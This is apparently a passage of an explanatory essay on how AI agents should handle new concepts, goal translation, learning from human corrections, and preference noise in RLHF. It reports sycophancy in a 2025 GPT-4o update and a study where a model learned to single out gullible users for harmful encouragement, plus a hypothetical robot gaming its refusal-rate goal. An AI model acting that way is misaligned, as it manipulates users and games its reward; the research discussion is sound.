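| Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only the second arrangement reaches the minimum for every question. Eisenstat proves that any two arrangements that come close to this minimum must contain concepts that approximately correspond. The agreement between natural latent variables is a special case, because a natural latent variable can be turned into a simple condensation. New concepts don't have to be definable in terms of old ones, which suits an agent whose ontology has just grown.

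Condensation makes a similar assumption about shared predictions. *Condensation and relevance* (Demski, 2026) notes that both theories start from a few variables that the agents share, such as the readings of scientific instruments. The agents need to agree that these variables exist, but not on every question about them. A robot that has discovered evenings meets this requirement, because it still has the same deliveries and refusals as before. But Eisenstat's theorem compares two ways of organising the same variables with the same probabilities, and the discovery changed the robot's probabilities.

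Demski also notes that some data cannot be condensed well, that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, and that the rule for fetching notebooks is artificial. Concepts may also not correspond one to one. For example, a random walk, in which something steps left or right at random, can be summarised by its positions at a few well-spaced moments. If someone else chooses different moments, each position in one summary can be estimated only from several in the other. A goal attached to a single concept would then have to be translated into a combination of several.

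Experiments have hardly begun. Kirchner used the score to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models, up to GPT-2 small. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity into features of which only a few are active at a time. They got 86 percent of the way to the best possible score on artificial data with known concepts. On the openings of children's stories, they beat an older method that looks for the directions of greatest variation. The older method did better when the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first. Kirchner did not test whether two good representations of the same data agree, which is the part of the theory that matters for carrying a goal from one ontology to another.

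### Three policies for the goal

An agent that adds a concept can translate its goal into the new ontology and act on the translation. This works well when the new model is nearly the same as the old one or when the goal depends on concepts that the new model keeps. A mistranslation gives the agent no warning, because it doesn't make the agent's predictions any worse. A completely scrambled goal might produce behaviour strange enough for people to notice. Armstrong rates the danger highest when the new goal still resembles the old one but contains many errors, because people would struggle to detect the change.

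The agent can instead predict outcomes with the new concepts and keep evaluating them with the old ones. It forecasts an outcome in full detail, drops the new details with the map $q$, and applies the original reward function. This is always possible when the new ontology only divides old categories more finely. When the new ontology replaces the old one, as quantum physics replaced indivisible atoms, such a map may not exist.

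Better predictions can also make an old goal worse to pursue. Suppose the robot takes its goal to be minimizing the refusal rate over all deliveries. Once its model has separate rates for evening and earlier deliveries, it can predict that adding morning cups will lower the overall rate. If it increases the earlier deliveries from 28 to 79 and keeps the evening deliveries at 12, the overall rate falls from 25 to 15 percent, but the owner refuses between 13 and 14 cups instead of 10. The robot could not have planned this before it had the concept of evening, because it would have expected extra cups to leave the rate unchanged.

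The most careful policy is for the agent to keep several readings of its goal and ask people when those readings conflict. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests first narrowing the readings down using people's preferences about their own preferences, such as consistency, simplicity and respect for the individual. If several remain, the agent should pursue a conservative mix of them. It would check with people at first, and later continue by itself where they could no longer guide it.

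Different mixes lead to very different behaviour. Suppose the diamond agent has 100 hours and can make either 3 grams of carbon-13 diamond or 1 gram of carbon-12 diamond per hour. It doesn't know whether carbon-13 counts and thinks both readings equally likely.

| What the agent maximises | Hours on carbon-12 | Grams if all carbon counts | Grams if only carbon-12 counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two readings | 0 | 300 | 0 |
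| Sum of their logarithms | 75 | 150 | 75 |
| The worse of the two | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Maximizing the plain average makes the agent ignore the narrow reading completely, even though that reading has an even chance of being right. Maximizing the sum of logarithms makes it produce some diamond on either reading, and changing the units for one reading doesn't change the plan. Asking is better than any of these plans. An agent that knew the answer would make 300 grams or 100, an average of 200, but without asking it can expect at most 150, so a question is worth as much as 50 grams of diamond.

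Sometimes the agent can find an action that satisfies every reading of its goal. The coffee robot could stop serving coffee in the evening, which would lower the overall refusal rate to 7 percent and eliminate evening refusals. The drawback, which Ba identified, is that the robot would no longer notice if the owner's evening habits changed.

### Separate standards for predictions and goals

These policies imply different answers to how readily an agent should enlarge its ontology. An agent that automatically translates its goal should be slow to add any concept that affects it. Let $g$ be the average gain per decision from acting on the new concept, $r$ the probability that the translated goal is wrong, and $\ell$ the loss per decision if it is. With $H$ decisions left and a computational price $c$, adding the concept is worth

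$$H(g-r\ell)-c,\qquad\text{which is positive when}\qquad r<\frac{g-c/H}{\ell}.$$

If a refused cup has a reward of −1, the concept of evening raises the robot's reward by about 0.1 per delivery. Suppose a mistranslated goal would lower it by 0.5 per delivery. Then, even ignoring the computation required, the robot should add the concept only if the chance of a mistranslation is below 20 percent.

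An agent that will run for years can add concepts to its predictions on weaker evidence, because the computation is spread over more decisions. It has no such reason to be less careful about its goal, since a wrong goal does harm at every decision. The longer horizon does give it more reason to ask its owner about the goal. If the chance of a mistranslation is 10 percent, a question that settles the matter saves an average of 1 unit of reward over 20 deliveries and 10 units over 200, while the owner has to answer it only once.

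An agent can enlarge its ontology for prediction without changing its goal at the same time. The robot can start using "evening" in its forecasts as soon as the evidence justifies the computation, and leave its target alone until the owner or designer has said what the target should mean. Until then, it should avoid plans that look good on only one reading of the target, such as making the owner far too much coffee in the morning. An agent that can't separate the two decisions has to hold both to the stricter standard needed for changing a goal, and will predict worse as a result.

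Asking works only if the agent can still recognise the people it is supposed to ask, and if its concept of a person depended on the old ontology, that concept may have split too. The people may also not have an answer yet. A designer who always meant the target to apply to each part of the day can say so, but one who never thought about it has no preference for the robot to discover. Further questions will then help only if they lead the designer to make a decision.

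## Human corrections that fit no known preference

An owner who dislikes the way a robot carries a cup may push its arm somewhere else, and the robot then has to work out why. Suppose the owner wanted to protect a laptop, but the robot has no concept of distance from a laptop. It will try to explain the push using the features it does have, such as the cup's height above the table, and may start carrying cups lower even though the owner didn't ask for that.

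The push could also have been a clumsy attempt to lower the cup, so the robot again has to decide whether it is seeing noise or evidence of a missing concept. Here the missing concept is something a person cares about, and a mistake will change the robot's goal as well as its forecasts.

### A model of imperfect choices

Research on learning from people usually assumes that they choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. Each action $u$ has a cost $C_\theta(u)$, which is a reward function with its sign reversed: a sum of features, each multiplied by a weight in the list $\theta$. The probability of an action falls exponentially with its cost:

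$$P(u\mid\theta,\beta)=\frac{e^{-\beta C_\theta(u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{-\beta C_\theta(u')}} .$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks low-cost actions. If two actions differ in cost by 1, the person picks the better one half the time when $\beta=0$, 73 percent of the time when $\beta=1$ and 95 percent when $\beta=3$. Researchers call a person who chooses this way noisily rational.

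Designers usually fix $\beta$, which represents how rational the person is, in advance. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) estimates it along with the reward weights. If a person looks irrational under every reward function the robot can represent, the robot may lack the feature that explains their behaviour. The method also fixes the overall size of the weights, because doubling them all and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged. Otherwise the robot could not distinguish a careless person from one with weak preferences.

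The coffee record shows how an estimate of $\beta$ can conceal a missing concept. Suppose the robot has only one reward function, which scores accepting a cup 1 unit higher than refusing it. The 30 acceptances in 40 deliveries then fit $\beta=\ln 3$, or about 1.1, and the robot concludes that the owner wants coffee but is rather careless about taking it. The best estimate is 2.6 for the deliveries earlier in the day alone, but 0, the lowest value allowed, for the evening deliveries, because the owner took fewer than half of those cups.

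### How much to learn from a push

Evaluating every combination of weights and $\beta$ takes too long while someone is holding the robot's arm. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) introduced a shortcut in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. The robot works out how the push would alter its planned path, and how that would change the features it knows. It then calculates the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. People tend to avoid unnecessary effort, so if a much smaller push would have been enough, the person was probably trying to change something other than those features.

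Let $\lVert u\rVert^2$ be the effort of the actual push, $\lVert u^*\rVert^2$ the effort of the smallest sufficient one, $k$ the number of independent directions in which the person can push, and $\lambda$ the weight people put on effort. The probability of the actual push is then approximately proportional to $\beta^{k/2}e^{-\beta\lambda(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2)}$. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives the most likely value,

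$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)} .$$

For a small example, let the owner push in two directions, down and sideways, with $\lambda=1$. The robot's only feature is the cup's height.

| Push | Down | Sideways | Effort | Least effort for the same height | $\hat\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly down | 3 | 0.5 | 9.25 | 9 | 4 |
| Mostly sideways | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.11 |

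The first push lowers the cup efficiently. The second also lowers it, but takes ten times the effort of a push straight down. A robot that assumes every correction reflects a preference would still infer from the second push that the owner wants cups carried lower.

To decide how low is too low, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and compared the estimates. The robot uses this comparison to calculate a probability $w$ that its features explain a new push, and then updates its weights by

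$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\alpha\,w\,\Delta\Phi,$$

where $\Delta\Phi$ is the change in the features and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. With $w=1$ this is the ordinary update. With $w=0.1$ the robot learns a tenth as much, and with $w=0$ it ignores the push. When the robot and the person are working on a task together, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it could stop and ask for clarification instead.

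### Tests on a robot arm

The first test of the idea in the 2020 paper used whole demonstrations and the full calculation instead of the shortcut. Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

When participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations pointed to the right weights with a high $\beta$. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot lacked, it found only low values of $\beta$ whatever weights it tried. Both results are what the method needs, but two other tests went less well. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop mattered instead. And when participants tried to keep the cup close to the table,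 a feature the robot did have, many single demonstrations looked clumsy because the robot's formula favoured dropping to table height at once, while most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot could clearly identify the feature only by combining all 12 demonstrations.

Another 12 people then pushed the arm to correct its path. The robot did not learn during this test, so the researchers could afterwards calculate $\hat\beta$ for the same push with and without the relevant feature. The estimates were significantly higher with the feature (p = 0.0017). Without it, they were close to zero, yet the pushes still changed the other features enough to mislead a robot that treated them as reliable.

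The main user study, which both papers report, also had 12 participants. The arm carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and participants pushed it towards a path they had seen beforehand. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. In those tasks, the robot that estimated $\beta$ ended up significantly closer to the desired path than one that treated every push as reliable (p = 0.001), and its weights varied less. When the robot had the feature, the methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated $\beta$, though they did not think it understood the task any better.

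That last result is unsurprising, because the method only prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing. A robot with no concept of the cup's angle will still carry the cup at the wrong angle, however often the owner corrects the robot.

### Teaching the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) gave the robot a way to learn the concept. When $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person for "feature traces". To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. They repeat this from several heights and in several directions.

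A small neural network learns a function $\phi$ that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The training assumes that the value falls along each trace, so any two states on a trace give a comparison. The probability that state $s$ ranks above state $s'$ is

$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}},$$

which is the model of imperfect choices again, so an occasional wobble in the wrong direction does little harm. Further comparisons encourage all the traces to start at the same value and end at the same value. The traces averaged 39 states, and ten traces of that length give 7,410 comparisons along the traces and 90 between their ends. The robot then adds the feature with a weight of zero, returns to the push it could not explain, and uses it to update the weight.

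The usual alternative is to collect demonstrations of the whole task and fit a neural network to the person's reward function. In three tasks where the robot lacked one feature, feature traces gave a more accurate reward function at every amount of data tested (p < 0.0001), even though the demonstrations contained more states. Error fell steadily with extra traces but not with extra demonstrations. A demonstration has to show what matters and how to balance it against everything else, whereas a trace isolates one feature and covers bad states that a good demonstration would avoid.

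Twelve people new to the method taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces each. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. Reward functions built on them were still more accurate than those learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical robot. However, all the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

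With this method, the robot does not have to search a list of candidate features, because the person usually knows why they pushed. Instead, the method mainly requires the person's time, which a false alarm wastes.

### A known feature in a new place

A low $\hat\beta$ can also mean that the robot has the right feature but learned it too narrowly. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that learned to avoid a laptop while the laptop stood in one place. The robot's feature depends on the positions of everything in the scene, and the robot doesn't know which object the feature belongs to. If someone moves the laptop and then pushes the robot's arm away from it, no existing feature explains the push.

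A robot that treated every unexplained push as a missing feature would now learn a second laptop feature, and a third when the laptop moved again, so these features would amount to a list of exceptions. Lourenço and colleagues warn that this leads to an "arbitrarily growing feature representation", in which accidental correlations cause further mistakes.

The test checks whether an old feature would explain the push if that feature had moved with its object. The robot shifts both its planned path and the corrected path back to where the laptop used to be, and recalculates $\hat\beta$ there for each feature. In the simulation, the laptop feature was zero along both paths at the new location. After the shift, it added up to 20.13 along the planned path and 18.6 along the corrected one, so the push had reduced it. A feature for a nearby vase stayed at zero. The robot therefore attached the laptop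 feature to the laptop's new position. If no shifted feature had explained the push, the robot would have asked the person to teach it a new one.

The evidence comes from one simulated scene with a laptop and a vase. The method also assumes that each push concerns a single feature, and it is simplest when the robot knows which object has moved. But the check takes only computation, so it makes sense to run it before asking anyone for ten traces.

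### Features that people forgot to show

The robot may also have a feature and still not know how much it matters, because the person paid little attention to it while teaching. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, published in May, give each feature its own $\beta$. The probability of a demonstrated path $\tau$ becomes

$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

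where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the path. The data depend only on the product $\beta_i\theta_i$. If it is close to zero, the person may not care about the laptop ($\theta_i=0$) or may care but have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright ($\beta_i=0$). No number of similar demonstrations can separate these explanations.

Variation in a feature across demonstrations is a warning sign, because someone who is controlling, say, the distance to the laptop will keep it fairly constant. The robot compares each feature's variance with that of simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to it, and a language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the remaining feature in a request, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.

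In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, this request improved the learned reward function by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking for more demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and asking after the robot had shown its current behaviour made it worse by 0.016. Much of the benefit came from the robot assuming that the person was attending to the feature it had named, and giving that feature more weight. Without this weighting, the explained request made the reward function worse by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The study did not test the diagnosis, because the robot always named the right feature.

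*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the same team's October paper, replaces the extra demonstrations with easier questions, in which the robot shows two possible paths and asks which the person prefers. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards its estimates for the poorly taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the most informative question, which tends to compare paths that differ in the feature it is unsure about. In simulation, this improved the learned reward by 13 percent after five questions and 11 percent after ten, compared with a standard method that started from the original estimates. The best single result was a 30.8 percent improvement.

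Telling people which feature to consider also helped significantly in a study of 12 people, in which the researchers again supplied the correct diagnosis. However, if people consider only the laptop, their answers don't show how to balance it against the cup's height, and in the simulations with one poorly taught feature, the early gains later declined. A wrong diagnosis is also harmful, because it makes the robot discard a good estimate.

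Neither method can discover a feature missing from the robot's list. Like the agent that Ma and colleagues describe, the robot expects to learn nothing from asking about something its model omits.

### Clumsy hands and missing features

A low $\beta$ is an unreliable warning mainly because a clumsy person produces one too. The mostly sideways push in the table gives $\hat\beta=0.11$ whether the owner was avoiding a laptop or trying to lower the cup with an unsteady hand. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish an error in the robot's features from an error in its model of the person, and Lourenço and colleagues leave the same problem for future work. A robot that learns less from inefficient pushes will learn least from people who find its arm hard to move, even when its features already represent what they want.

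Repetition helps if clumsy errors go in all directions. Suppose an unsteady hand typically pushes the cup about 3 units to one side or the other, and a missing feature would produce a consistent sideways push of about the same size. If the robot starts with even odds, Costa's formula for Neptune gives the following odds of a missing feature:

| Number of pushes | Average push is 3 units to the right | Average push is zero |
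|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |
| 4 | 2.2 to 1 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 9 | 18 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |

Nine odd pushes that agree are good evidence that the person has a preference missing from the robot's model, but a single push is almost no evidence. A robot that asks for ten traces after one odd push therefore asks too soon, unless a mistake would have serious consequences.

However, clumsy corrections can also be consistent. An owner who always stands on the left may push the arm to the right every time, and each repetition would strengthen the robot's mistaken belief that it is missing a feature. The robot can tell a missing feature from a clumsy habit by checking what the pushes depend on. If the laptop moves to the other side of the table and the owner starts pushing left, the laptop probably matters. If the owner still pushes right, the robot should revise its model of the owner instead.

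A high $\hat\beta$ can also mislead. If the robot also had a feature for distance from the table's edge, the sideways push would be a fairly efficient way to change it, and $\hat\beta$ for that feature would be 1. The robot might then learn to avoid the edge and never detect that it lacked a concept of the laptop. Bobu and colleagues conclude that a robot with many features needs many varied corrections before it can detect that one is missing, because any of its existing features may fit a push by accident.

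### Moving the objects instead of the arm

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (October 2026), Ngui, McBeth and Amato let the person provide that variety directly. The robot repeats the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the arm's path never changes, its speed, length and posture cannot explain the correction.

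In one test, a cup stood beside the laptop, and only the laptop mattered. None of the tested models could learn this from traces made by moving the arm, because moving away from the laptop also meant moving away from the cup. When the traces moved the laptop instead, a model that described each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned roughly the right feature. Two more flexible models marked too wide an area as dangerous, and the network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* could not connect the feature with the laptop.

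Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would find the method natural. Moving an object can also be ambiguous, since moving a laptop away from the robot's path may also bring it closer to the edge of the table. Still, the method should suit people who can easily pick up a laptop but struggle to guide a robot arm.

### Careless in the evening

The coffee record contains the same ambiguity. It is strong evidence that evenings are different, but the owner may not want coffee then, or may want it as much as ever and be answering at random because they are too tired to pay attention. Someone answering at random would refuse at least 8 of 12 cups 19 percent of the time. The record favours a refusal rate of two in three over random answers by only about 2 to 1.

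Both explanations require the concept of evening, but they imply different goals. The robot should stop bringing evening coffee if the owner dislikes it, but should perhaps leave the cup on the table if the owner is just inattentive. If the true refusal rate is two in three, the robot would need about 53 evening deliveries to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the answers being random, so it would do better to ask the owner one morning.

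## Telling one person's quirks from shared values

Suppose a company runs coffee robots in a thousand homes and wants them to share what they learn. One owner sends back most evening cups. If the company adds a rule that people dislike coffee in the evening, the other 999 households lose their evening cups because of one person's habit. If it discards the refusals as noise, this owner will keep getting unwanted cups, and so will anyone else with the same taste.

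Developers of language models face the same choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well with the reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this feedback as noisy, subjective and varying between annotators. The standard reward model still gives each answer a single score for everybody.

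### Four causes of an unexpected answer

| Cause | Example | What more feedback would show | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The owner waves away a cup they wanted | The same person often answers differently next time | Ignore it |
| Personal taste | This owner dislikes evening coffee | The same person repeats the answer, but most others don't | Store it for this person |
| Unrecorded context | The owner has an early shift tomorrow | The answer changes with the circumstances | Record the context |
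| Missing shared value | People dislike interruptions during phone calls | Different people give the same answer independently | Add it to the shared ontology |

People often slip and pick the option they like less. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and did so again three days later. They chose the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where they had first called one answer slightly better. If a person picks their real favourite with probability $p$ each time, the two choices match with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. A match rate of 68 percent then implies $p=0.8$, or one slip in every five choices.

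People can also be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of AI responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again later, no rating moved by more than one point. Agreement between annotators was much weaker, at 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Staying within one point is a lenient standard, but the annotators seem to have had their own stable ideas of what "similar" means.

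*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects feedback but is missing from the training data. It proves that standard preference learning combines answers from different hidden contexts by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others the voters rank below it. Annotators who know this can gain influence by misreporting their preferences. The paper proposes estimating a range of scores for each answer, because a wide range can reveal hidden context.

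### How much to learn from one person

A hierarchical model treats each person's preference as a common part plus a personal deviation. If $y_{ij}$ is the $i$-th correction from person $j$, then

$$y_{ij}=\mu+u_j+e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the common part, $u_j$ is the person's deviation, with variance $\tau^2$ across people, and $e_{ij}$ is a random slip with variance $\sigma^2$.

Suppose the robot knows $\mu$ and has $n$ corrections from one owner, with average $\bar y_j$. It can estimate the owner's preference as $w\bar y_j+(1-w)\mu$. The expected squared error is

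$$w^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+(1-w)^2\tau^2 .$$

The first term comes from slips that have not averaged out, and the second from treating the owner as more typical than they are. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives the best weight on the owner's own data:

$$w=\frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\tau^2=0.5$ and $\sigma^2=4$, the weight is 0.38 after 5 corrections and 0.86 after 50. If the owner asks on average for coffee 1 degree hotter than usual, the robot should serve it 0.38 degrees hotter after 5 corrections and 0.86 degrees hotter after 50. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because the estimate relies partly on other people's data, and less so as the person supplies more of their own.

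Under the same model, one person's corrections can teach the system only a limited amount about everyone else. The average of 50 corrections from one owner estimates $\mu$ with a variance of 0.5 + 4/50 = 0.58, and even a million corrections from that owner would leave the variance at about 0.5. One correction from each of 50 owners gives a variance of 4.5/50 = 0.09. A system that ignores who made each correction would treat both sets of 50 as equally informative, and so greatly overrate the single owner's.

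In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of this kind to 27,375 ratings of AI responses, with a separate deviation for each of the 1,095 participants.

### Repeated answers and clean labels

To use this weight, the system has to know how much of the disagreement is lasting. Suppose the company asks many owners, once each and anonymously, whether they want evening coffee, and half say yes. This could be because every owner is undecided and answers at random, because half always want it and half never do, or because nobody cares but the form has no third option. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no number of anonymous forced choices can distinguish these cases.

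Asking the same people twice helps. Code the answers as +1 and −1, and let $m$ be a person's average answer. Two answers disagree with probability $(1-\mathbb E[YY'])/2$. The expected product $\mathbb E[YY']$ is $(\mathbb E[m])^2$ for two different people and $\mathbb E[m^2]$ for one person asked twice, so

$$D_{\text{different people}}-D_{\text{same person}}=\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(m).$$

If everyone answers at random, both disagreement rates are 50 percent and the lasting part is zero. If half the owners always say yes and half always say no, different people still disagree 50 percent of the time, but no owner's answer changes when the question is repeated. The company must also offer a "don't mind" option to find out whether owners don't care. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues needed both repeated questions and this option to decide reliably whether to average the disagreement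 away, personalise or ask further.

When real people answer the same question twice, they may remember their first answer, which makes their views look more stable than they are. Hidden context can also look like taste if it stays the same for both answers. For example, if the company questions an owner twice during one week of early shifts, the shifts may influence both answers.

Errors in ratings of single answers raise a similar problem. Let $a$ be the share of ratings that should be positive, $f_1$ the chance that a positive judgement appears as negative, and $f_0$ the chance of the opposite error. The share of positive ratings the system sees is

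$$(1-f_1-f_0)\,a+f_0 .$$

If 70 percent of the recorded ratings are approvals, the true share may be 70 percent with no errors, 90 percent with a 25 percent error rate in each direction, or 100 percent with 30 percent of approvals misrecorded. More ratings would make the 70 percent estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *CleanRM* that error rates that vary from answer to answer therefore generally cannot be identified from noisy feedback alone.

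Their method adds a few trusted labels, 5 percent of the training data in their tests, and adjusts the estimated error rates until the corrected noisy labels resemble the trusted labels of similar answers. The correction replaces a rating $r$, which is 1 or 0, with $(r-f_0)/(1-f_1-f_0)$, where $f_0$ is the estimated rate at which a true 0 is rated 1 and $f_1$ is the rate at which a true 1 is rated 0. If both rates are 25 percent, a positive rating counts as 1.5 and a negative one as −0.5. When 70 percent of the ratings are positive, the corrected average is therefore 0.9, the true share of positives.

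The table gives $R^2$ for predicting clean labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Best method without clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement over no correction therefore did not require clean labels. Estimating a separate error rate for each answer mattered more. With one rate for all answers, CleanRM's score on HelpSteer fell to 0.10.

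Pan and colleagues created the noise by flipping labels, so every flipped label was wrong. Human disagreement is harder to classify. In one of their examples, two responses are both appropriate, but one offers practical help and the other offers comfort. They suppose that the "true preference" is for practical help, so the choices of annotators who value comfort count as noise. Whoever writes the clean labels decides such cases, and the method extends that decision to the rest of the data.

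### A test for a shared feature

Before adding a feature to the shared ontology, a system should check that the feature recurs across people and predicts feedback held out from training, given by people who played no part in its discovery. If the system holds out only some of one owner's answers, that owner's habits will appear in both the training and held-out data, and the feature will pass even if it reflects only those habits.

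A concept can be worth sharing even when people's preferences about it differ. Suppose the company checks "evening" in 20 new homes and finds that five owners refuse every evening cup and fifteen accept them all. Overall, the owners refuse 25 percent of evening cups, the same as at other times, so the average effect is zero even though time of day matters a great deal in these homes. The system should add the concept, set its common weight to zero and let each robot learn its owner's personal weight.

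Research on language models suggests that such a shared list can stay short. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven preference datasets for understandable features of the answers and found that a small number accounted for most of the preference signal. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal in six datasets. Giving each annotator personal weights on the subjective features improved predictions further. A system can therefore accommodate many individual tastes without the unlimited growth in features that worried Lourenço and colleagues.

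A feature can pass the test without being a value. Movva and colleagues found that users of one public comparison site tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37 percent without reducing general performance. The votes showed what people rewarded at the time, and a developer may have good reason not to adopt that as a goal.

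### Learning to please

OpenAI had this problem with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it on 28 April.

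OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't show how much damage the ratings did by themselves.

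Flattery would probably pass the test for a shared feature, since it pleases many people and predicts approval from new ones. The developer can't detect the mistake of treating it as a shared value by collecting more thumbs-up ratings. They need other evidence, such as whether users still value the advice a month later, or whether they want an assistant that flatters them.

A system can also learn whom to flatter. Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on the approval of simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Even when only 2 percent of users in a therapy-like setting would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users and encourage them, while treating the others properly. In effect, it had added the category "gullible user" to its ontology. The category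 was accurate and improved the model's reward, but using it harmed the people it described. These users were fairly easy to recognise because their background descriptions hinted at gullibility.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people and measured how readily models affirmed a user's conduct when giving personal advice. Adding a memory profile of the user increased affirmation by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

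*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models agreed with claims they should have corrected or qualified. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised this rate by 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, which suggests that the models were adapting to the particular person. The users were synthetic and the questions invited agreement, so these figures measure sensitivity to a profile, not how often people encounter flattery.

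The same study found only a weak general preference for agreeable answers in human feedback. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But for invalid claims about moral or personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries to study diverse values. Whom a developer asks, and how, can therefore affect whether flattery looks like a shared value.

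A user's profile is a good reason to change the tone of an answer, but not to confirm a false claim. Personalisation need not make a model give in to the user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalisation made most of nine models more emotionally supportive but did not systematically change how they assigned blame in moral disputes. When users asked for open-ended advice, the personalised models were less inclined to accept their framing of the problem. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests separately whether an assistant gives in on facts, on values and on memories of things that never happened.

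### Minority values counted as noise

A system that guards too strongly against quirks will dismiss real values that only some people hold. Suppose 90 percent of owners like their coffee at 60 degrees and 10 percent at 55, and the slips again have a variance of 4. A new owner makes two corrections, which average 55 degrees.

| Assumption about disagreement | Estimate for this owner |
|---|---|
| It is all noise | 59.5 degrees |
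| Personal deviations follow one normal curve | 57.1 degrees |
| There are two groups of owners | 55.1 degrees |

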